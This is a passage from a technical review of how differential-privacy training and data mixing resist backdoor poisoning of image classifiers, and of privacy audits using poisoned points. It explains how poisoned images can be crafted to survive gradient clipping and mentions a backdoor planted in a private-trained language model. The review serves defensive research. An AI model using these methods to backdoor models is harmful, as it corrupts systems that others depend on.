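The voting threshold was much more useful, because raising it cut attack success with very little loss of accuracy. The preprint gives the chosen threshold for CIFAR-10 as 180 out of 200 votes. If an attack is meant to turn cats into ships and 170 teachers label a patched cat as a ship, the student never receives the image. It does receive an ordinary cat on which 190 teachers agree. The attacker therefore has to plant the backdoor in at least 180 teachers, with about ten poisoned images each.

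A threshold this high may not suit other networks. In *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy*, Malek, Mironov and colleagues (2021) found that thresholds above 75% of the teachers considerably reduced accuracy even without noise, because the student then trained only on the easiest images. Their teachers had no pretrained ImageNet features, which probably made agreement rarer.

The noise that gives PATE its privacy was a much worse defence. Adding enough noise in step 4 to defeat the backdoor also drastically reduced accuracy. Even at a noise level of 175, almost as large as the total number of votes, ε was 4, because the student received up to 10,000 labels. With half the base class poisoned, PATE with a threshold and no noise gave the best result of any method on CIFAR-10, but it has no differential privacy guarantee.

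This comparison is probably too hard on private PATE. Razmi and colleagues used 10,000 labels because fewer would leave out most of the poisoned images, which they considered unfair to the other methods. But PATE is designed to use few labels, and leaving out poisoned images is an advantage. Malek and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 student to 93.7% accuracy with 200 teachers and only 500 labels at ε = 1.6, although that budget protects only the labels. A random sample of 500 images from Razmi and colleagues' public set would include about 25 patched ones.

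### Why splitting the data helps without noise

Without noise, PATE is much like Levine and Feizi's voting defence, except that it also trains a student model on the results of the vote. With 200 teachers, such a vote is provably safe against at most 100 poisoned images, and Razmi and colleagues' attack used far more.

Wang and Feizi examined why voting still helps beyond the proven limit. They put a black square in the centre of some of their 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures and labelled those pictures as one target class. They compared a single network with a vote among 16 networks, for which the proven limit is eight.

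| Patch | Poisoned images | Average per network after splitting | Attack success, one network | Attack success, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1,281 | 80 | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| 1 × 1 | 3,843 | 240 | 80.89% | 2.13% |
| 16 × 16 | 32 | 2 | 70.27% | 22.51% |
| 16 × 16 | 128 | 8 | 95.04% | 83.50% |
| 16 × 16 | 384 | 24 | 98.27% | 97.25% |

Splitting helps, even though the poisoning rate stays about the same in every part, because each network gets fewer poisoned images and may memorise them without learning to respond to the patch on new pictures. Wang and Feizi call this poisoning overfitting. The large patch is so easy to learn that 24 poisoned images per network were enough, and the vote then gave almost no protection. Splitting also reduced clean accuracy on this difficult task, from 52.53% for one network to 18.29% for the vote.

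Malek and colleagues found related evidence when they tested memorisation. They gave 1,000 training images random wrong labels, trained a network, and measured how well an outsider could guess each image's wrong label. They used the guesses to estimate the network's actual privacy loss on the same scale as ε. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, they compared PATE with a label-private method called ALIBI, both at about 70% accuracy. The proven ε was 715 for PATE and 6.3 for ALIBI, but the estimates were 0.4 to 1.0 for PATE and 2.8 to 3.5 for ALIBI. PATE had memorised fewer wrong labels even though its guarantee was practically worthless. This shows that comparing different methods by ε can be very misleading, although scattered wrong labels are easier to suppress than a shared trigger.

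### Why label privacy might break the link

Label differential privacy applies the usual definition to training sets that differ only in the label of one example. The pixels count as public, including any patch the attacker added. The guarantee therefore compares the poisoned training set with one in which the patched images have their true labels. A network trained on that second set should not learn to associate the patch with the target class.

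As with ordinary differential privacy, the guarantee becomes very weak when hundreds of labels change, and it gives no protection against a clean-label attack.

The simplest label-private method is randomised response, which changes some labels at random before training. With *K* classes, each label stays the same with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + *K* − 1),

and otherwise becomes one of the other labels, each equally likely. With ten classes and ε = 1, a label survives 23.2% of the time and turns into each of the other nine 8.5% of the time. This damages correct and incorrect labels equally, so it doesn't single out the poisoned images.

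LP-2ST, from Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, improves on this by training in two stages.

1. Divide the training set into two parts, apply randomised response to the labels in the first part, and train a network on it.
2. For each image in the second part, rank the classes by the probability that this network gives them.
3. Keep only the *k* most probable classes, choosing *k* to make e^ε/(e^ε + *k* − 1) × (the sum of their probabilities) as large as possible.
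4. If the recorded label is among those *k* classes, apply randomised response within them. If it isn't, pick one of the *k* at random.
5. Train the final network on both parts with their new labels.

Steps 3 and 4 can remove an attacker's label completely. For example, an attacker might label a patched cat as a ship. If ε = 1 and the first network gives the image a 70% chance of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, the quantity in step 3 is 0.70 for *k* = 1 and 0.73 × 0.80 = 0.58 for *k* = 2, so *k* is 1 and the new label is always "cat". But if the first network has partly learned the backdoor and gives 45% to cat and 40% to ship, the quantity is 0.45 for *k* = 1 and 0.62 for *k* = 2, so *k* is 2 and the label "ship" survives 73% of the time.

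Razmi and colleagues found that exaggerating the differences between the first network's probabilities raised accuracy and, to their surprise, lowered attack success. They suggest that the first network ranks the base and target classes as the top two for a patched image, and that the adjustment makes the base class win more often. In the example above, the setting they chose for CIFAR-10 would change 45% and 40% to about 76% and 24%. The score would then be 0.76 for *k* = 1 and 0.73 for *k* = 2, so the new label would be "cat". The same adjustment would strengthen the backdoor if the first network slightly preferred "ship".

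ALIBI, which Malek and colleagues proposed, keeps the noise but lets the network correct for it during training.

1. Write each label as a list with a 1 for the recorded class and a 0 for every other class.
2. Add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/ε to every number in the list. Do this only once.
3. At each training step, use Bayes' rule to combine the noisy list with the network's current prediction for the image.
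4. Train the network towards the resulting probabilities.

The noisy list can change the odds between any two classes by a factor of at most e^ε. If the network's current prediction makes a patched cat 90 times as likely to be a cat as a ship, the strongest possible noisy label at ε = 1 only reduces this to 33 times. The network's prediction can therefore outweigh the attacker's label as long as the network recognises the cat before it learns the patch, after which its predictions support the wrong label.

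### Half the base class poisoned

With 2,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, LP-2ST at ε = 1 reduced attack success to 39% and had 78% clean accuracy. DP-SGD did best at ε = 0.5. For ALIBI, accuracy and attack success fell roughly in proportion as ε decreased, so a defender gained little by adding noise. The MNIST results followed similar trends, and PATE accounted for most of the settings that combined high accuracy with low attack success.

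Razmi and colleagues also tracked the training loss on clean and poisoned images for the other three methods. Without noise, the loss on poisoned images soon fell below the loss on clean ones. At ε = 1, the loss on poisoned images stayed higher throughout training for LP-2ST, while the two losses moved together for ALIBI. This fits ALIBI's weak results. When half the base class carries the patch, the patch predicts the wrong label very reliably, and label noise weakens that pattern no more than it weakens the real classes.

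DP-SGD resisted the poisoned images in the early epochs, so Razmi and colleagues suggest stopping training early. Hong and colleagues' measurements raised the concern that private training may only delay a backdoor, and this result supports it.

### Fewer poisoned images at ε = 1

Razmi and colleagues then fixed ε at 1 and varied the share of the base class they poisoned. Clean accuracy hardly depended on that share, but attack success rose with it. When they poisoned at most 10% of the base class, the attack had almost no success against DP-SGD, LP-2ST or ALIBI, and they reported a 10% loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 10% of a class is 500 images, or 1% of the training set. On MNIST, it is between about 540 and 670 images.

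The privacy guarantee can't explain this result, because at ε = 1 it rules out almost nothing once the attacker has poisoned ten images. The DP-SGD noise was also too weak to hide 500 images that all pushed the model in the same direction. With the preprint's batches of 512 images and 50 epochs, ε = 1 requires σ of about 2.8. The noise along any one direction then adds up to about 190*C* over the whole run, while 500 poisoned images could contribute up to 25,000*C*.

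A more likely explanation is competition from clean images of the same class. The patch covers only 16 of 1,024 pixels, so the pretrained layers extract similar features from patched and clean cats. When 10% of the cats are poisoned, there are nine clean cats with the correct label for every patched one with the target label, so training mostly links those features to the correct label. When half are poisoned, the numbers are equal, and the network can reduce its loss on the patched cats only by using the patch or memorising them. Nobody has tested this explanation for these networks.

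It's also unclear how well the attack would have worked with 500 images and no defence. Razmi and colleagues report its success rate without a defence only for the attack on half the base class. Abad and colleagues' results for other partly frozen networks vary too much to settle the question, from almost no success to almost 90%. If 500 images were barely enough to plant the backdoor in an ordinary network, private training contributed much less to the resistance.

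### Accuracy when the backdoor fails

In a final comparison on CIFAR-10, Razmi and colleagues poisoned 10% of the base class and looked for the largest ε at which each method kept attack success at or below 1%.

| Method | Largest ε | What ε protects | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIBI | 2 | Labels | 89.53% | 59 seconds |
| DP-SGD | 2 | Images and labels | 88.67% | 140 seconds |
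| PATE | no finite value | Nothing | 85.02% | 220 seconds |
| LP-2ST | 0.9 | Labels | 79.9% | 58 seconds |

ALIBI lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with the undefended network, and DP-SGD lost 2.6. These losses are far smaller than those in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, and they show that a network can resist this backdoor and still classify clean images well. PATE met the target without any noise but was less accurate than DP-SGD and ALIBI, so the advantage it had against 2,500 poisoned images did not hold against this weaker attack.

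The table also gives some evidence that the attack could work with 500 images. The largest ε that kept attack success within 1% for DP-SGD and ALIBI was 2, so success must have passed 1% at the next weaker privacy level tested. How far it rose isn't reported, so the size of the protection is unknown.

If these defences themselves caused the resistance to backdoors, clipping can't be the only component that matters. ALIBI and LP-2ST add noise to labels and need no gradient clipping, and PATE in this table used neither clipping nor noise. It is harder to tell which components of DP-SGD matter, because Razmi and colleagues give no figures for clipping without noise (σ = 0).

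DP-SGD and ALIBI have the same ε but don't provide equal privacy, since ALIBI leaves the images unprotected. Ghazi and colleagues add that the two budgets are based on different definitions of a changed example.

Razmi and colleagues chose each method's settings by measuring both accuracy and attack success, and they prioritized accuracy when the two conflicted. A real defender doesn't know the trigger and can't measure attack success, so they could easily choose a worse clipping norm or voting threshold. Razmi and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for the clipping norm. They also left out data augmentation because it weakens backdoors by itself, which makes the comparison cleaner but less like ordinary training.

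The CIFAR-10 results apply most directly to someone who trains a small classifier on top of trustworthy pretrained features. The attacker could not alter those features, and the private methods didn't have to learn them from noisy gradients or labels. The short training times also depend on this setup. When Malek and colleagues trained whole networks, their version of PATE needed 1,000 to 1,500 times as much computation as ALIBI.

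## A poisoning attack designed to survive gradient clipping

Razmi and colleagues attacked every private training method with the kind of patch that works on ordinary networks. An attacker who expects private training might choose different poisoned images. Jagielski and colleagues designed some in 2020, although their aim was to measure how private DP-SGD really is. Their poisoned points left a clearer trace in the trained model than a corner patch did, so tests with ordinary triggers may overstate how well DP-SGD resists poisoning. However, the trace only let them tell poisoned models from clean ones, which is much easier than making a trigger change how a model labels new images.

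### Measuring ε by poisoning

Ma and colleagues used the proven ε to set an upper limit on the effect of poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues reversed the argument and used poisoning to set a lower limit on the true ε, which may be lower than the proven one. Researchers call this a privacy audit.

1. Train many models on the clean data, and many more on the same data with *k* examples replaced by poisoned ones.
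2. Choose a test that separates the two groups, such as whether the model's loss on the poisoned point is below some threshold.
3. Train fresh models of both kinds and count how many pass the test.

Let *p*₁ be the probability that a poisoned model passes and *p*₀ the probability that a clean one does. With δ = 0, group privacy requires *p*₁ ≤ e^(*k*ε) · *p*₀, and therefore

ε ≥ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀)/*k*.

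Suppose all 500 poisoned models pass and none of the 500 clean ones do. With 99% confidence, the true probability of passing is at least 98.95% for poisoned models (*p*₁) and at most 1.05% for clean ones (*p*₀). The ratio of these bounds is about 94, and its logarithm is 4.54. If a single poisoned point produced this separation, ε is at least 4.54, but if it took eight points, ε is only guaranteed to be at least 4.54/8, or 0.57.

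With 500 models of each kind, 4.54 is also the highest value the audit can give, even for training with no privacy. A low result can therefore mean strong privacy, a weak attack or too few models.

### The corner patch barely registers

Jagielski and colleagues used small two-class versions of Fashion-MNIST (T-shirts and trousers) and CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes and cars). They trained a logistic regression model and a neural network with 32 hidden neurons. For CIFAR-10, they put these models on top of a frozen network pretrained on other photographs.

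The ordinary backdoor put a 5 × 5 white square in the top left corner of the image. On Fashion-MNIST, it never gave a lower bound on ε above 0.11, even when training used clipping but no noise and so had no finite ε. On CIFAR-10, it gave no positive lower bound. Jagielski and colleagues explain that poisoning the pretrained model would take a large number of images.

### Pushing where clean images don't vary

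In logistic regression, an image's gradient is the image itself multiplied by a number that depends on how wrong the model is. Ordinary poisoning mislabels the image to make that number large, but clipping removes this advantage. Jagielski and colleagues instead changed the gradient's direction.

Suppose the model's weights typically vary between training runs by 1 along one direction and by 0.01 along another. A poisoned point that moves the weights by 0.1 is hard to detect along the first direction but obvious along the second. An attacker who targets the second direction therefore needs only a small gradient, which clipping does not change.

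The attacker finds such a direction by using singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, to identify the one along which the clean images vary least. The poisoned point is a pattern in that direction, scaled to about the length of an ordinary image and labelled with the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The attacker inserts *k* copies of it.

This also helps explain why the corner patch did badly. The top left corner of a clothing image is usually dark, so clean images vary little there too. But a white 5 × 5 square has a length of 5, and a typical Fashion-MNIST image has a length of about 12. After clipping, only about 0.4*C* of a patched T-shirt's gradient lies along the patch, and the rest comes from the T-shirt. The adapted point contains no T-shirt, so nearly all of its gradient lies in the useful direction.

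An attacker can't directly choose the features that a frozen pretrained network produces. Jagielski and colleagues instead adjusted the pixels over 10,000 steps until the features lay mostly in low-variance directions, while keeping every pixel within the normal range.

The attacker can't avoid the privacy noise in this way, because DP-SGD adds equally strong noise in every direction.

### Clipping, noise and starting weights

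Across the Fashion-MNIST tests, the adapted point gave an average ε 3.84 times as high as the corner patch. The next table shows the adapted attack's results for the small network, using whichever of one, two, four or eight copies worked best. "Fixed start" means every training run began from the same weights.

| Proven ε | σ | Fixed start, *C* = 0.5 | Fixed start, *C* = 2 | Random start, *C* = 0.5 | Random start, *C* = 2 |
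|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.02 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.61 | 1.90 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 2.15 | 2.43 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| no finite value | 0 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

At a proven ε of 1, a fixed start gave values from 0.13 to 0.15, the highest at *C* = 1. All these models had a training accuracy between 96% and 98%, so accuracy can't explain the differences in the table.

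Jagielski and colleagues conclude that the measured ε depends more on the clipping norm than on the noise, but this holds only with a random start. In that case, at *C* = 0.5, removing all the noise made almost no difference, while raising *C* to 2 increased the measured ε from 0.10 to 0.79. With a fixed start, the clipping norm hardly mattered, and noise reduced the measured ε from 4.54 to about 0.13.

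The random starting weights probably explain this. Clean images hardly change the weights along the attacker's chosen direction, so the starting values in that direction persist through training. In this network, those values have a standard deviation of about 0.05. One poisoned image appears in 24 batches, and with the study's learning rate and *C* = 0.5 it can directly move the weights by only about 0.007 in total. Even eight copies move them by less than 0.06. Tight clipping therefore already makes the poison's effect hard to distinguish from random variation in the starting weights, and adding noise does little more to hide it.

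The results on the Purchase-100 shopping records fit this explanation. A higher learning rate and more epochs let each poisoned record move the weights more than 50 times as far. With a random start and *C* = 2, adding enough noise for a proven ε of 16 lowered the audit's result from 4.52 to 0.76.

The protection that clipping appears to give in the Fashion-MNIST table thus depends on short training from initial weights the attacker doesn't know. Someone who starts from a public pretrained network loses part of it.

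### Telling models apart is not a backdoor

An audit can succeed even when the poisoned model behaves almost normally. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a private training method with a claimed ε of 0.21 on MNIST. They added one mislabelled digit with a checkerboard in the corner and trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without.

They tested whether the loss on that digit fell below 2.64. It did in 4.92% of the poisoned models and 0.17% of the clean ones, which was enough to prove that ε was above 2.79. ε was this high because a programming error made the noise too small by a factor equal to the batch size.

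This would have been useless as a backdoor. A loss of 2.64 means the model gives the wrong label a probability of about 7%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing randomly among ten digits. More than 95% of the poisoned models gave it an even lower probability. The test also used the same image that was in the training set, whereas a backdoor has to work on new images.

For the adapted point too, Jagielski and colleagues measured the model's response to the pattern itself and didn't put the pattern on other pictures. Their results show that clipping doesn't erase the effect of every small group of poisoned points, but they include no attack success rate to compare with Du and colleagues' 0.3%.

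The audit limits how much the theoretical guarantee could improve. In the earlier example with ε = 1, the simple group-privacy formula kept a backdoor's success below 50% for up to 5 poisoned images. Even if a better proof reduced ε to the 0.15 measured with a fixed start, the formula would cover only 35 images, so guaranteeing protection against hundreds would require a different argument.

### Audits have become much tighter

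Later audits have come much closer to the proven ε, partly by giving the auditor more control. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) nearly matched it on ordinary datasets with only two training runs. However, the auditor had to see every update to the model, which someone who only adds images to a training set can't do.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used only the final model but chose the starting weights. They pretrained the network on similar images so that clean images had short gradients from the beginning and the poisoned image stood out.

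Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, tested the adapted point on all ten classes in networks trained from scratch. These are the results of both studies at a proven ε of 10:

| Study | Training | Poisoned point | Measured ε, MNIST | Measured ε, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Whole network, fixed start from random weights | Blank image | 3.41 | 0.69 |
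| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Whole network, fixed start from pretrained weights | Blank image | 6.48 | 4.96 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Last layer of a pretrained network | Adapted point | not tested | 9.33 |
| Modi and colleagues | Whole network, fixed start from random weights | Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.47 |
| Modi and colleagues | Whole network, fixed start from random weights | Adapted point | 3.46 | 2.93 |

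Annamalai and De Cristofaro give 9.33 for the last-layer test in their results section but 8.30 in their introduction. Both figures are close to the proven bound of 10. The corner patch had shown nothing in this setting in 2020, which was a poor guide to what the best poisoned point could do. The setting resembles that of the pretrained CIFAR-10 classifiers that Razmi and colleagues attacked.

They also found that a large clipping norm *C* weakened the audit, whereas in 2020, with a random start, a large norm had usually strengthened it. Raising *C* increases the noise without lengthening gradients that are already short.

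The adapted point isn't the best choice for every dataset. Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022) found in *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* that it weakens when the data vary about equally in all directions, since no direction then has especially low variation. An ordinary image altered to raise the model's loss worked better on Fashion-MNIST, but the adapted point worked better on CIFAR-10. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), poisoned images tuned on a small network trained without differential privacy also gave tighter audits of larger networks trained with it. An attacker could therefore prepare poisoned images without access to the victim's model.

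Some of these figures are too high. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* points out that many audits try several thresholds on the same models and report the best result, so chance inflates the reported figures. Correcting for this reduced published values by 5% to 93%. Both studies in the table chose their thresholds this way. Jagielski and colleagues chose theirs on separate models, but they reported the best of four values of *k*, which introduces a milder form of the same problem.

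Modi and colleagues also propose a defence that drops the five images with the largest gradients from each class in each epoch. Each image's gradient depends on the other images only through the privately trained model, so the filter doesn't weaken the proven guarantee. It reduced the adapted point's measured ε to 0 on both datasets and lowered test accuracy by less than one percentage point.

That result is for one conspicuous point, but a backdoor attacker can add hundreds of less conspicuous ones. When Modi and colleagues let an attacker choose 500 identical gradients just below the filter's cut-off, the filter made no difference. An attacker who can only submit images controls the gradients less precisely but can still make them shorter.

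### Has anyone adapted a working trigger?

Ali and colleagues came closest to such an attack by using softened labels, which produce shorter gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, they poisoned 600 images and trained a fully connected network with *C* = 4 and σ = 0.01. The ordinary backdoor succeeded only 10% to 20% of the time, while the soft-label version reached about 63%. This is direct evidence that a defence that looks strong against an ordinary trigger can fail against an adapted one. But the noise was far too weak for meaningful privacy, and the success rate varied widely between epochs.

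The advantage disappeared on a convolutional network, where the ordinary labels worked better. Ali and colleagues suggest that shortening the gradients gets them through clipping but makes them easier for noise to hide. At σ = 1, training resisted the backdoor when 1% of the images were poisoned, but with 3% poisoned the attack succeeded 85.9% of the time. Poisoning more images seems to have helped the attacker more than changing the labels.

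Other attacks that get past DP-SGD give the attacker more power. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), the attacker changes the code that computes the loss, and in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026), malicious participants in federated learning control their own updates. Nobody seems to have published an attack on image classifiers that optimises its trigger against DP-SGD, works only through the training images, and beats an ordinary patch at a meaningful privacy budget.

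The low-variance method is an obvious starting point for designing an attack that survives gradient clipping, but a pattern that is easy to detect in an audit may not make a good trigger. Seddik and Seddik's trigger, which worked well in ordinary training, lay along the direction in which images vary most.

An attacker with enough poisoned examples may not need to adapt the attack. *Amulet* reports an ordinary backdoor against a three-billion-parameter language model trained with DP-SGD at ε = 1. Private training suppressed the backdoor when there were few poisoned records, but with 3,367 the attack succeeded 97% to 99% of the time, about as often as without any defence.

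## Noise and mixing applied to the images instead of the gradients

DP-SGD limits a poisoned image's influence at each training step. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) alters the images instead. It averages several training images, adds random noise to the result and trains an ordinary network on these mixtures. If the mixtures satisfy differential privacy, any network trained on them does too, so Ma and colleagues' theorem on poisoning applies.

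Their best result against a patch came from CutMix, a cut-and-paste form of mixing, used without noise and therefore without a privacy guarantee. It lowered the attack success rate from 45.6% to 7.0% and slightly raised clean accuracy. However, the patched images in that test had correct labels, while the standard attack uses mislabelled images.

### Mixup, CutMix and Laplace noise

Mixup replaces each training image with a pixel-by-pixel average of *k* randomly chosen images and averages their labels too. With *k* = 2, a cat and a ship become one picture in which both look half transparent, labeled 50% cat and 50% ship.

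CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels by area. If a piece of a ship picture covers 30% of a cat picture, the label becomes 70% cat and 30% ship.

Practitioners normally use both techniques to improve accuracy. Neither gives differential privacy by itself, because some mixtures can arise only if one particular image is in the training set. *InstaHide* (2020) proposed hiding private images by mixing them and applying a random mask, but other researchers reconstructed the originals. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* describes an attack that works even when the defender adds further augmentation.

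DP-InstaHide replaces the mask with Laplace noise. It adds to each pixel a random number *u* with probability density proportional to e^(−|*u*|/σ), where σ sets the size of the noise. Shifting this distribution by a distance *d* changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(*d*/σ), which is the kind of limit differential privacy requires.

*InstaHide* compares two ways of disturbing CIFAR-10 images: adding Laplace noise to each image, and mixing in another image with the same average size as the noise. As the disturbance grew, accuracy fell from about 94% to about 10% with noise but stayed above 90% with mixing.

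### Why mixing *k* images divides ε by at least *k*

Suppose a training set has *n* images, and no two of them differ by more than 1 when the differences at all pixels are added up. A program draws *k* images at random, averages them and adds Laplace noise of scale σ. It repeats this until it has *T* noisy mixtures. Borgnia and colleagues proved that the mixtures are differentially private with δ = 0 and

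ε = *T* · ln(1 − *k*/*n* + (*k*/*n*) · e^(1/(*k*σ))) ≤ *T*/(*k*σ).

The proof compares the training set with the same set minus one image.

1. The removed image would have been in any given mixture with probability *k*/*n*. Mixtures without it have the same distribution in both cases.
2. In a mixture that does contain it, exchange it for another training image. Each image has a weight of 1/*k*, so the average moves by at most 1/*k*, and the noise limits the change in probability to a factor of e^(1/(*k*σ)).
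3. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives a factor of 1 − *k*/*n* + (*k*/*n*) · e^(1/(*k*σ)) for one mixture.
4. The factors for *T* mixtures multiply, so their logarithms add up to ε.

For single images, the simpler bound is *T*/σ, and mixing *k* images divides it by *k*. The full formula falls faster. These are the values for CIFAR-10 with 50,000 mixtures and σ = 16/255, one of the noise levels that Borgnia and colleagues used:

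| Images per mixture, *k* | Simple bound, *T*/(*k*σ) | ε from the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 797,000 | 256,000 |
| 2 | 398,000 | 5,500 |
| 4 | 199,000 | 211 |
| 8 | 99,600 | 51 |

All of these budgets are far too large to rule out a successful attack. Even at ε = 51, changing one image could multiply the probability of an outcome by a 23-digit number. Doubling the noise to 32/255 with eight images per mixture lowers ε to about 14.

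The *k*-fold improvement also depends on what the mixing is compared with. A defender could instead add noise to each image once and train on those fixed copies, which gives ε = 1/σ, or about 16 in this example. With mixing, each image has 1/*k* of the weight in a mixture but appears in about *k* of the 50,000 mixtures. These effects offset each other, and the formula never gives an ε below 16 at this noise level. Mixing therefore gives no more privacy than the simplest alternative, but it does less harm to accuracy.

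The actual guarantee may be even weaker. Augmentation normally draws fresh mixtures in every epoch, and 40 epochs would make both *T* and ε 40 times larger. Two CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can differ by up to 3,072 in total, while the theorem allows only 1. If σ is in pixel units, as the fractions of 255 suggest, the noise is thousands of times too small for the stated ε. Borgnia and colleagues also don't mention adding noise to the mixed labels, so the proof doesn't seem to cover an attacker who changes labels.

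### A patch on correctly labelled images

For the patch experiment, Borgnia and colleagues added a random 4 × 4 pattern to CIFAR-10 training images of the target class, at a different position in each image, and left the labels correct. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the poisoned dataset, then added the pattern to test images from another class and counted how often the network assigned those images to the target class.

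They patched either 500 images, which is 10% of the target class and 1% of the training set, or all 5,000 images in the target class. The results are averages over 20 runs with different pairs of classes.

| Training | Clean accuracy, 10% of class patched | Attack success | Clean accuracy, whole class patched | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 45.6% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Mixup | 94.4% | 23.9% | 85.3% | 99.8% |
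| CutMix | 95.1% | 7.0% | 94.2% | 14.1% |

Patching the whole class lowered clean accuracy by about nine points under ordinary training. Unpatched trucks make up a tenth of the test set, so accuracy would fall by roughly this much if trucks are the target class and the network recognises them only by the patch.

A backdoor patch still accurately predicts the label after mixup, because averaging an image of a patched truck with one of a deer halves both the strength of the patch and the truck's share of the label. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), which uses mixup as part of a defence for partly labelled data, also notes that mixing leaves the trigger pattern intact.

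CutMix weakens the connection between the patch and the truck label because it sets labels by area, and the patch covers only 1.6% of the picture. A mixture may contain most of a truck without the patch, or the patch with very little truck. If all cut sizes are equally likely, mixtures of a patched truck and another picture are labelled about two-thirds truck on average when the patch is visible and one-third when it isn't. The network also learns from pieces of truck without the patch, which explains why clean accuracy recovered to 94.2%.

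CutMix thus suppressed a backdoor without clipping, noise or any loss of accuracy. Mislabelled images would be a harder test, because the rest of the picture doesn't match the wrong label and the network relies more on the patch to predict it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier version of the experiment, averaged over only four runs. With CutMix, the attack succeeded 23% of the time when 10% of the class was patched and 36% when the whole class was patched. CutMix defended better than mixup in both versions, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

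Borgnia and colleagues also tested two subtler backdoors in the 2021 paper. The first was a hidden-trigger attack, in which the trigger never appears in the training images. Mixup reduced its success rate from 60% to 20%, and CutMix reduced it to 10%. The second attack combined a visible trigger with correct labels and small pixel changes. Its success rate fell from 65% to 25% with mixup and to 15% with CutMix.

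### The comparison with DP-SGD

Borgnia and colleagues compared how well mixing and DP-SGD resist Witches' Brew, Geiping and colleagues' triggerless attack on one chosen picture. The attack again altered 1% of CIFAR-10. It succeeded 86.25% of the time against DP-SGD and 5% of the time against mixup with four images.

However, the 2020 paper suggests that these two figures come from different attackers. It reports results both for an attacker who ignores the defence and for one who prepares the poisoned images on a network trained with the same defence:

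| Training | Success, attacker ignores defence | Success, attacker prepares for defence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| MaxUp | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

MaxUp here makes four copies of each image, blacks out a random square in each, and trains on the copy with the highest loss.

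The 86.25% attack success rate against DP-SGD is for an attacker who prepares for that defense, while the 5% against four-way mixup is for one who ignores mixup. A fair comparison uses the same kind of attacker for both defenses. An attacker who ignores the defense succeeds 77% of the time against DP-SGD and 5% against four-way mixup, and one who prepares for it succeeds 86% and 55% of the time. Four-way mixup still does better, but by much less when the attacker knows about it.

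The DP-SGD noise in that comparison was also very light, as the small loss of accuracy shows. At a noise level of 0.05, DP-SGD resisted both attackers better than four-way mixup did, although its accuracy was about six points lower.

The training also wasn't DP-SGD in the usual sense. According to the 2021 paper, the program clipped the gradient of the whole batch rather than each image's gradient, because ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. A single poisoned image could therefore still supply most of the clipped gradient. The noise levels also aren't comparable with σ in the earlier experiments, because σ is relative to a limit on each image's gradient. For these reasons, the comparison is weak evidence that mixing works better than properly implemented private training.

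CutMix did much worse here than against the patch, probably because the attacker's changes cover the whole image, so any pasted piece contains some of them.

### Mixing and noise together

Borgnia and colleagues tested the full method, with mixing and Laplace noise, only against Witches' Brew and an attacker who prepared for the defence. They plot ε and attack success separately for different noise levels and numbers of mixed images, but don't give a value of ε for any particular success rate. They conclude that the theory predicts the defence's success "surprisingly well".

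The agreement can only concern the general trend. At budgets between 14 and several hundred thousand, the guarantee allows the attack to succeed every time, so any protection in practice must come from something the theorem doesn't account for.

The strongest result came from MaxUp with noise of 16/255, which stopped the attack completely. But the theorem covers only mixup, so mixing has no proven advantage in this combination. There seems to be no published test of the full method against a patch trigger.

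The abstract of the later workshop version, by Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2022), keeps the *k*-fold theorem and describes it as a foundation for building defences, but drops the claim that the method outperforms other private methods against poisoning.

### Later tests against backdoors

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* also supports CutMix. It put a 4 × 4 patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, again within one class. Pasting in pieces of other training images, which is equivalent to CutMix, reduced attack success from 69.9% to 25.8% for a noisy checkerboard and from 79.7% to 25.6% for a Firefox logo. Clean accuracy stayed above 91%. With DP-SGD, clean accuracy fell to about 69% and the logo attack succeeded 94.4% of the time.

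Pasting in squares of random noise worked about as well as CutMix against the checkerboard attack, holding it to 29.8%, but left the logo attack at 66.1%. The network apparently learns to ignore noisy squares more than it learns to ignore small patches in general.

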